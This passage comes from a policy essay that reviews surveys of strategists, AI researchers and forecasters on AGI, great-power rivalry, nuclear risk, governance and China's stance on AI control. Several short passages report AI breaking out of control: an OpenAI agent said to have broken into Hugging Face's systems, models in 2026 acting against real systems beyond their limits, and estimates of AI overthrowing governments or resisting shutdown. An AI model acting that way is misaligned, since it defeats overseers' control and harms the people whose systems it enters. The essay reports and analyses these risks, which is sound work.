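Based on these totals, at least 47 percent of respondents must have expected AGI but not a dominant America or China, even if all of the 11 percent who expected such dominance also expected AGI. That is about four-fifths of everyone who expected AGI, assuming that nearly all respondents answered both questions. Aschenbrenner's view that AGI would quickly give its owner overwhelming power therefore seems to have little support in this group. However, some respondents may have expected AGI only around 2035,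 which would leave little time for it to change the balance of power by 2036.

The Atlantic Council's respondents expected different countries to lead in different kinds of power. Nearly three-quarters thought the United States would lead militarily, while 58 percent thought China would have the leading economy. They split almost evenly on technological innovation, with 47 percent choosing the United States and 44 percent China. Two of the council's own economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, replied that the forecast about China's economy was very likely wrong. They noted that Bloomberg's economists had expected China to overtake the United States by the early 2030s but had since moved the date to the mid-2040s. Strategists may hold on to a forecast after the specialists who made it have revised it, and the same could happen with forecasts about AI.

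### Companies and the winners from growth

Three-quarters of CFR's respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states because of AI. Nearly 70 percent thought frontier labs and large technology firms would gain the most, ahead of armed groups, criminals and civil society. The takeaways article describes this as a belief that the labs will be "the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035", which goes slightly further than the survey question. A company can gain more than any other non-state actor and still be much weaker than a government.

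IST's results suggest how companies might gain such leverage. Many respondents wrote that the government lacked the technical staff to judge AI for itself and had to rely on what vendors said about their own products. One warned that companies could use this ignorance to shape policy in their own interests. Some of the same people thought the companies' products failed badly in national-security work, which suggests that an agency can come to depend on a supplier even if it thinks poorly of the products.

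CFR's two articles give different figures for how many respondents expected AI's economic gains to be concentrated. The full results say a little more than 50 percent expected the gains to be concentrated among a few in the most developed economies, while the takeaways article says 68 percent expected concentration. The difference is probably because the questionnaire offered separate answers for gains going to advanced economies and gains going to a few private actors anywhere. The 68 percent figure combines the two, and the lower figure seems to count only the first.

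The takeaways article also says that 64 percent thought poorer countries could benefit meaningfully only after a fundamental shift in how AI is built, towards models that need less data, energy and computing power. But CFR asked a milder question: how new paths to development would come about if they did. The closest answer was that AI becomes cheap and widely accessible. That could happen through a new kind of model or because prices keep falling, so respondents who chose it may not have been thinking about a technical breakthrough.

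### Would war become more likely?

Just over 40 percent of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected a world war, defined as a conflict among great powers on several fronts, by 2036. The share was 40 percent a year earlier, when the council first asked the question (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2035*, 2025). In the latest survey, 43 percent of those who expected such a war thought it would begin over Taiwan or in the nearby seas. Seventy percent of all respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years.

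None of this is direct evidence about AI, because the council didn't ask whether AGI would make a war over Taiwan more likely, and a person could expect one for reasons that have existed since 1949. Other answers about war moved sharply from year to year. The share expecting someone to use a nuclear weapon within a decade rose from 37 to 48 percent between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, then fell to 22 percent in 2025. Expectations of a world war barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so many respondents must now expect one without nuclear weapons.

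People from the Global South, a loose term for countries outside the wealthiest industrialised group, were somewhat more pessimistic. Forty-eight percent of them expected a world war, compared with 40 percent of the others. Among respondents who expected one, 35 percent of those from the Global South thought it would begin in the Middle East, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Seventy-six percent of the Global South group expected China to have the top economy, while 54 percent of the others did. But the group had only about 80 people, more than half of them from Latin America and the Caribbean. Aylward and colleagues compare the regions' answers on war and national power but not on AGI or the effects of AI.

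Fifty-four percent of IST's respondents said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 percent said it would reduce it, and 27 percent were uncertain. Most of the remaining 12 percent said the effect would depend on factors such as how the two countries used AI and which was ahead. CFR's respondents also thought putting AI into military systems made great-power conflict more likely.

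IST's figures suggest broad agreement that AI will raise the risk of conflict, but not about the size of the increase. When IST asked how AI would reshape conflict, only 23 percent of respondents chose new conflict between great powers. Nineteen percent expected more frequent regional wars, 15 percent expected no significant change, and 32 percent were unsure.

IST's respondents worried most that military AI would make decisions move too fast for human commanders. In a ranking of the dangers of military AI, 62 percent put this in their top three. Brundage's fear of a "flash war" is similar.

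### The nuclear questions

Forty-two of IST's respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, answered a separate set of questions about nuclear forces. Half were concerned about adding current or near-term AI to the systems governments use to detect attacks and to control and communicate with their nuclear forces. Twenty-one percent were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. As a group, the 42 respondents trusted AI most for protective tasks and least for decisions about command.

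These specialists most often chose two dangers, mistaken or ambiguous recommendations from an AI system and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Each was in the top three for 62 percent of them. They expected automation bias to be worse under time pressure. In their written answers, they feared an accidental nuclear war more than a deliberate attack. For example, an AI system might misread sensor data during a crisis and report incoming missiles, and a president might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

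Mueller, the RAND political scientist, doubts that wars start by accident, so he and these practitioners disagree about what to fear. The questions may have encouraged this difference, because they mostly concerned AI inside nuclear systems and dealt much less with the danger that preoccupies Fearon and Aschenbrenner, an AGI that could find and destroy an enemy's missiles. Still, 76 percent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 percent expected no significant change.

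Some respondents shared Rendall and colleagues' worry that weaker nuclear states might automate their launch decisions, and feared that such a system would malfunction. The specialists also thought AI could help prevent war, chiefly by helping countries check that others are keeping their promises. Fifty-nine percent supported using AI to verify treaties, 62 percent supported bans on particular uses of it, and 72 percent supported confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information to reduce suspicion.

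### Good on balance, with a chance of disaster

For several years, the Atlantic Council has asked whether AI will be good or bad for global affairs over the next decade. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) reported the results for 2023, when opinion was more divided than it has been since.

| Survey | Respondents | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 288 | 51% | 38% |
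| Late 2024 | 357 | 58% | 29% |
| Late 2025 | 447 | 56% | 32% |

The latest change is too small to mean much, especially since different people may answer each year. In 2023, 56 percent of respondents over fifty were positive about AI and 33 percent were negative, while 39 percent of younger respondents were positive and 52 percent were negative. Men were more positive than women, and people in business were more positive than everyone else. A panel made up mostly of men over fifty will probably make foreign-policy specialists as a whole look more optimistic about AI than they are.

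These respondents were more optimistic about AI than about the world. In the latest survey, 63 percent expected the world to be worse off in 2036 than it is today, so at least 19 percent must have expected both a worse world and a positive effect from AI. Fourteen percent named job losses and disruption from technologies such as AI as the biggest threat to global prosperity, up from 6 percent a year earlier, but 30 percent named war between major powers.

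IST's respondents gave a median chance of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. They split evenly, 39 percent to 39 percent, on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system.

Losing control apparently didn't mean catastrophe to most respondents. Only 26 percent of those IST surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing a disaster that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many must therefore have had something much milder than a machine takeover in mind, perhaps a program that escapes its operators and does limited damage before someone stops it. Without a shared definition of "outside human control", the median of 33 percent is hard to interpret.

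According to Mauro's account of the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate of one in three doesn't support that. Tkeshelashvili also pointed out that the survey closed right before an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Respondents might have given higher estimates a month later, or they might have decided that they had already predicted such an incident.

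### The 61 percent

IST reports that 61 percent of respondents rated the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they considered acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents separately for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and for the most risk that society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk lower. The 61 percent figure is the first two groups combined. But respondents chose ranges, not exact numbers, so someone who saw a 2 percent risk and would accept 4 percent could count as "at" the limit while being below it.

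Parts of IST's report overstate the result. The discussion says most experts believe the risk already exceeds their own threshold, and a heading in the appendix says much the same. The correct figure is 45 percent of those who answered both questions, or less than a quarter of the whole sample. Many of the others declined to name a threshold, and 24 percent of those who answered that question said they were too uncertain to name one.

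Even by the smaller figure, about 25 people with national-security experience thought their country was taking part in something more dangerous than it should accept. Thirty-five percent of respondents would accept only a chance of catastrophe below 1 percent, while 12 percent would accept a chance of 20 percent or more for the sake of AI leadership. Two officials could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

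### Rules they want but don't expect

CFR's respondents agreed most about governance. More than 80 percent expected international rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. The median answer was 29 on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. Only 5 percent expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

The Atlantic Council's respondents were similarly gloomy about international bodies, and 71 percent expected the United Nations to lose influence. But when asked where global cooperation would grow most, 20 percent chose technology governance, putting it narrowly ahead of climate change in first place. In 2023, about 14 percent had chosen technology governance and 49 percent climate change. Technology governance rose to first place more because expectations of climate cooperation fell so sharply than because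 confidence in rules for technology grew.

More than 70 percent of CFR's respondents thought that a serious accident within three years would make governance more coherent, and only 9 percent thought that it would have little effect. A binding treaty also scored above 70 percent. For mass protests, 44 percent expected governance to become more coherent and 35 percent expected little effect. CFR asked how much each event would matter if it happened, not which was most likely to happen, so these results don't support the takeaways article's claim that an accident is "the most likely trigger for change".

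A mild version of such an accident happened in July and August 2026, after CFR's survey had closed, when AI models broke through their limits and acted against real systems. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for a briefing, state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, and campaigners called for an investigation. These were American institutions responding to American companies. A larger accident might push governments towards common rules, but each government might also blame a rival and tighten its own rules.

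CFR also asked who would be most likely to drive a binding international framework if one emerged by 2035. The most common answer, though not a majority, was an agreement between the United States and China. Respondents also expected the European Union to be important. Because the question was conditional, a person could choose the US-China answer while thinking such an agreement will almost certainly never happen. Brandt and Segal call it a dim prospect, and 53 percent of respondents thought a conflict between the two countries would fragment governance further.

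IST's respondents wanted more international agreement than they seemed to expect. Sixty-one percent supported American efforts to negotiate arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 percent opposed them. Most who chose "other" supported them conditionally, for instance because they doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. But when IST asked what would reduce the risk of catastrophe, international coordination came last, with 44 percent rating it effective. Testing came first, at either 74 or 79 percent, since IST's report gives both figures.

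These practitioners had the clearest views on particular uses of AI. Ninety-six percent said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70 percent would forbid AI from starting military actions that could lead to escalation between states. A smaller majority, 56 percent, would ban systems that kill without human authorisation. According to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, the Atlantic Council's respondents expected armies to use such systems.

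IST's respondents were split fairly evenly on speed versus safety. Thirty-eight percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. They had firmer views about what to build. IST offered four combinations of narrow or general purpose with low or high autonomy, and only 10 percent would give priority to AI that is both general and highly autonomous, the combination closest to what many people mean by AGI. Yet most of these practitioners expect something like AGI within ten years.

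### Membership and the missing scholars

Some of the differences between the surveys probably come from who answered them. CFR's respondents included many business people, who would naturally notice the growing influence of AI companies. IST's had spent years preparing for attacks and accidents, and many already worked on the risks of AI. The Atlantic Council's panel contained more foreigners and generalists, for whom AI was one change among many. The think tanks also asked different questions, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the respondents and how much from the wording. Asking all three groups the same ten questions would settle this fairly cheaply.

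International relations scholars are mostly absent from these surveys, and it isn't clear that anyone has polled them about AGI. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary in Virginia would be well placed to do so. For its October 2024 poll, it tried to contact every international relations scholar at American colleges and universities. *TRIP Snap Poll 21 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) reports that 705 of 5,026 responded, or 14 percent. Because the researchers knew who was in the whole population, they could check how respondents differed from it. Women, for instance, made up 31 percent of the scholars but 27 percent of respondents.

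The TRIP poll was about that year's presidential election and had no question on AI, but its method is useful because it asked scholars for probabilities, while the Atlantic Council usually asks whether something will happen. On average, the scholars saw a 32 percent chance that China would use force against Taiwan under a Trump administration. A few weeks later, 65 percent of the Atlantic Council's respondents agreed that China would try to retake Taiwan by force within ten years.

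The strategists may have been no more worried than the scholars, even though their estimate was about twice as high, because the scholars were asked about four years and the strategists about ten. If the annual risk stays constant, a 32 percent chance of an attack over four years becomes about 62 percent over ten.

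## What do AI researchers and forecasters expect?

Any prediction that AGI will upset the balance of power depends partly on what the technology can do and how soon. AI researchers ought to know more about this than diplomats, though they have no special training in how states behave. But they have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. They defined this as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers implied a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Researchers from Asia expected it much sooner than those from North America.

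In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, including Dafoe, asked more directly about politics. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 524, or 17 percent, answered at least some questions. Those who answered were more likely to work at universities than those who didn't, and 91 percent were men. Zhang and Dafoe had put similar questions to 2,000 American adults a year earlier, so the two groups' answers can be compared on a scale from 0 to 3.

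| | AI researchers, 2019 | American public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Trust in the US military | 0.73 (those working in the US) | 1.56 |
| Importance of managing the risks of US-China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The researchers most trusted scientific associations and international research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. They trusted the European Union more than the UN. Among companies, they trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft most, and Facebook least of the American ones. They rated Chinese companies below every American company except Facebook. However, respondents who had gone to university in China trusted both Chinese and American companies more than respondents who had studied in the United States did.

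The surveys' questions were worded differently. Researchers had to imagine that each organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, while the public rated its confidence in each one to develop or manage AI. The wording probably doesn't explain why the two groups differ over the military, which most Americans trust on nearly everything.

Researchers ranked US-China competition last of 13 issues, well below the others, but this result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage each issue carefully. A researcher who thought the rivalry was dangerous, and that governments would only make it worse, could have given it a low score.

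The researchers had much firmer views about military work. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools and 6 percent for logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation built such weapons.

Some AI workers acted on similar views during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so this is only weak evidence that the 31 percent meant what they said.

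### Dictators, dangerous groups and a question of wording

In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, Grace's team ran its third survey, with 2,778 researchers taking part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports how much concern they thought eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information worried them most, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was 73 percent both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. It was 71 percent for AI making economic inequality worse.

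These answers support two fears that political scientists had raised, Dafoe's about robust totalitarianism and Fearon's about small groups with biological weapons. They don't show that researchers expected either to happen, because an unlikely scenario can still deserve extreme concern. They also don't show what researchers thought about the balance of power between countries, since a dictator could use AI to crush dissent at home without gaining power abroad.

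In the survey's best-known result, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But the date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 69 years later, in 2116. The two dates should be close together, because machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job.

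Expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive can shift by decades when the survey question is worded differently, so a government can't learn much from them about how long it has to negotiate a treaty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats framing as one of the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to respond. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, though within each group, the people who responded could still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

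*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a finding that 38 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed humans at everything.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part in the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume somebody would build high-level machine intelligence. This is a fair complaint about the extinction figures, but it matters less for the answers about authoritarian control, since a government doesn't need superhuman AI to watch its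 citizens.

### What newer expert panels found

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a study in which 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries rated 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. The study used the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* lists the five risks with the highest expected severity as AI with dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false or misleading information. Three of the five are familiar subjects in international politics.

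TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the experts in the Delphi study saw a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks if current trends continue. IST's survey used a higher threshold for disaster, more than 10 million deaths, and only 26 percent of security practitioners saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing one before 2050. The Delphi study's catastrophes could include a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and one very bad cyberattack might cause losses on that scale without killing anyone.

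The experts then considered a world in which governments and companies take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study itself, lists five that still had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- power centralisation

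Competitive dynamics ranked near the top of the other list but is missing from this one. The experts apparently thought practical measures could do more about racing than about the concentration of power. Many strategists would say the opposite, because they doubt that rivals can verify any agreement to slow down.

The experts also judged national security, information and finance to be the three most vulnerable sectors. For national security, this means AI could damage security institutions or the people they protect. It doesn't imply that one country would gain on another. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

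The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that compares the forecasts of AI experts, the public, and "superforecasters", people who have been unusually good at predicting world events. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a large effect, but closer to Ding's picture of AI than to Aschenbrenner's.

On average, the panel's experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" AI progress scenario. The first report presented this as a 23 percent chance that the scenario would happen, but the organisers corrected it after critics objected. These are different claims, because an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid.

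AI researchers seem most worried about AI that does AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about whether it would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

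### Almost everyone expected too little

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

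| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the mathematics test FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
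| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The mathematics forecast is the most embarrassing, because people who had published at top AI conferences made it and were wrong by almost three decades. Todd made the same kind of mistake when he gave only a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Superforecasters have since changed their forecasts. In the spring of 2026, the panel asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage only three- to four-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, it had already reached three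 hours in April.

This record is a good reason to discount the older surveys' late dates for AGI, including 2047, but a much weaker reason to think that forecasters underestimate political change. Most of them expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Power also depends on adoption, so AI can improve a lot on tests before power shifts. The misses share a cause, because AI progress sped up after 2024 and nearly everyone who expected the older, slower trend to continue was wrong about several things at once.

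### Could software alone produce a decisive lead?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to stress how badly AI systems learn on the job, but now expects superintelligence by 2030, a view he defends in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

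They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data, but its AI systems find ways to use the chips more efficiently. That makes the systems better at AI research, so they find further improvements. Erdil accepts that this might happen but doubts that the loop would continue long enough to deliver, say, ten years of progress in six months.

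The answer to this question largely determines whether a short lead in AI could become decisive. If Kokotajlo is right, a country that starts the loop six months before its rival could be a decade ahead by the time the rival starts. Export controls on chips would then matter less than which country had the better algorithms when the loop began. If Erdil is right, progress will keep requiring more chips, data and electricity, and the country in second place will have time to respond.

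A lead in software is also easier to steal than a lead in data centres, as Paul Christiano pointed out in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. If nobody slows down, he sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect the ones they have. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through the intelligence explosion, and American labs would then be afraid to slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. Aschenbrenner also wanted tighter security at the labs, but his aim was for America to win the race.

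Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, but both said the United States should stop antagonising China if a safe path to superintelligence will need a global treaty. Their estimates differed, at 20 and 50 percent, but they wanted similar foreign policies because even a 20 percent chance is high enough to make a plan worth having.

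### What insiders have asked for

Open letters show what some informed people will say in public, but not how many of their colleagues agree. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a single sentence saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. That sentence committed them to very little, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The chief executives of the leading AI companies were not among the early signatories.

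Several of those companies' leaders did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development. They wanted a slowdown to be possible if the world needed one, but did not ask for one.

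This careful wording helped people with different politics to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which nobody would stop alone. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, called a US-backed effort vital to "the liberties of the free world". Gao seems to see a common danger, while Ryan seems to think it matters which country is in charge.

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The many anonymous signatures suggest that some employees thought signing might harm their careers, even though their bosses had also signed.

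By September, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports this estimate and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three estimates cover different periods and assume different conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. People who think the risk is negligible also have less reason to announce it.

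The insiders' requests face the same obstacle as any arms-control proposal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that would all gain from restraint but each fear being the only one to show it. Governments have the same fear. According to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), President Trump has resisted slowing AI because China might gain an advantage. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

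Amodei's position shows how hard it is to separate safety from rivalry. In the same week as *Pacing the Frontier*, he warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's and called for a crackdown on companies that copy American models on an industrial scale. Chinese observers could reasonably ask whether he wanted to slow frontier AI development in general or just China's.

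## How do experts and leaders outside the United States see it?

CFR, the Atlantic Council and IST mostly surveyed specialists who were American or lived in North America. Their own country might win a race to AGI, which affects what they worry about. Governments outside the United States and China have the more practical problem of needing good AI from somebody else, with little say over what it costs, who can switch it off, or what happens when it goes wrong.

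### Does Beijing see a race to AGI?

Xi Jinping did not mention AGI or superintelligence when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He talked about upgrading traditional industries and said AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one. He added that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The speech is close to Jeffrey Ding's view of AI, in which the country that uses it most widely gains the most.

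The conference gave a similar impression. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes it in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Many visitors were looking at humanoid robots. The AI company Moonshot's stand was fairly bare, although its new Kimi K3 model had just drawn strong reactions from policymakers in Washington. A young woman working at the stand told Sacks that the model was "the next DeepSeek moment".

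All this fits CNAS's view that China is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, but it is weak evidence about China's intentions. A president inviting the world to cooperate has no reason to announce a race, and China would not show a secret AGI project at a trade fair.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Beijing to compete vigorously over adoption, and thinks free Chinese models are a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She says companies might stop giving their models away because training costs keep rising and more powerful models are riskier to release. But Xi's speech suggested to her that China isn't ready to stop yet.

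Chinese scholars and scientists were debating AI and rivalry with America long before this speech. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, in his 2018 essay *The Age of Uneasy Peace*, expected the two countries to compete mainly in economics and technology, while nuclear weapons kept them from war. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, proposed in 2020 that their governments discuss which uses of AI-enabled weapons to rule out. The AI scientist Zeng Yi, who was much more alarmed, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and he signed that year's one-sentence statement on that risk.

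These three show that Chinese experts don't all think alike. Yan's confidence in nuclear deterrence resembles Fearon's, while Zeng would have more in common with Geoffrey Hinton than with most strategists in Beijing or Washington. All three spoke before the systems of 2026 existed, and none was forecasting who would build AGI first.

Censorship makes it harder to know what other Chinese experts think. After Xi's speech, state television featured Yao Xu, who helps run a centre on AI governance at Fudan University. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) introduced the speech as a systematic account of China's "propositions and solutions". A scholar in that setting is unlikely to say that Xi has misjudged the technology. When a Chinese expert doesn't mention AGI, the reason could be caution, lack of interest, or a belief that the term is American marketing,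 and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### What Chinese officials mean by control

Xi did talk about the dangers of AI. He wanted laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and measures to prevent "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in the DigiChina forum that this was his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. In January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general.

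The Chinese wording is more ambiguous than the translation. Chinese officials have long said that AI should be *kekong*, or controllable. According to Arcesati, this can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xi's newer term, *shikong*, is closer to a machine running out of control. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before, seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati thinks China's leaders may not share the worries of Western safety researchers.

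Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gives a more political explanation. When Chinese models lagged behind, officials could treat the safety of the most capable systems as a distant problem and regulate applications instead. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, China has a reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the new language will lead to action, since China still requires little of the companies that build the underlying models.

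American and Chinese negotiators could therefore agree that humans must control AI but mean different things by it. One side might want proof that a model won't resist being shut down, and the other might also want assurance that it won't criticise the government. They could still cooperate on shutdown, but they would have to write that requirement down precisely.

China and the United States openly disagree about national security. Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", presumably referring to American limits on chip exports. Many American strategists think these limits make the world safer by preserving their country's lead. They look like an attempt to hold China back when seen from Beijing, which is how a security dilemma usually begins.

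### Depending on someone else's AI

*The AI Divide*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), gives the best-developed account of what this rivalry means for other countries. By their figures, the United States and China have 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of its top machine-learning researchers. Winter-Levy and Leicht focus mainly on middle powers such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which are rich or capable enough to use AI well but too small to build frontier systems alone.

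Winter-Levy and Leicht note that a British hospital or French bank using AI usually sends each request to a data centre that an American company controls. A government can store oil or ammunition in case a supplier cuts it off, but it can't store AI's answers to questions nobody has asked yet. They argue that losing access would do limited harm today because few essential services depend on frontier AI, but that the threat becomes more serious as hospitals, power grids and armies adopt it. They also point out that China has already used rare-earth exports to pressure other countries, and that the United States has used its security guarantees to win trade concessions from Europe.

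Building data centres at home helps only partly, since the chips wear out and the models need updates. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but their models are weaker than the best American and Chinese ones. Staying away from AI altogether wouldn't work either. A country could miss almost all of the benefit and still suffer all of the harm, because criminals and hostile armies would use AI anyway and foreign companies with AI workers would undercut local ones.

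Winter-Levy and Leicht see three ways to keep access:

| Strategy | Example | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally closely with one of the two powers | United Kingdom | Privileged access | Sudden cut-off after becoming dependent |
| Play them against each other | Malaysia | Cheap access and better terms | Fails if the world splits into blocs |
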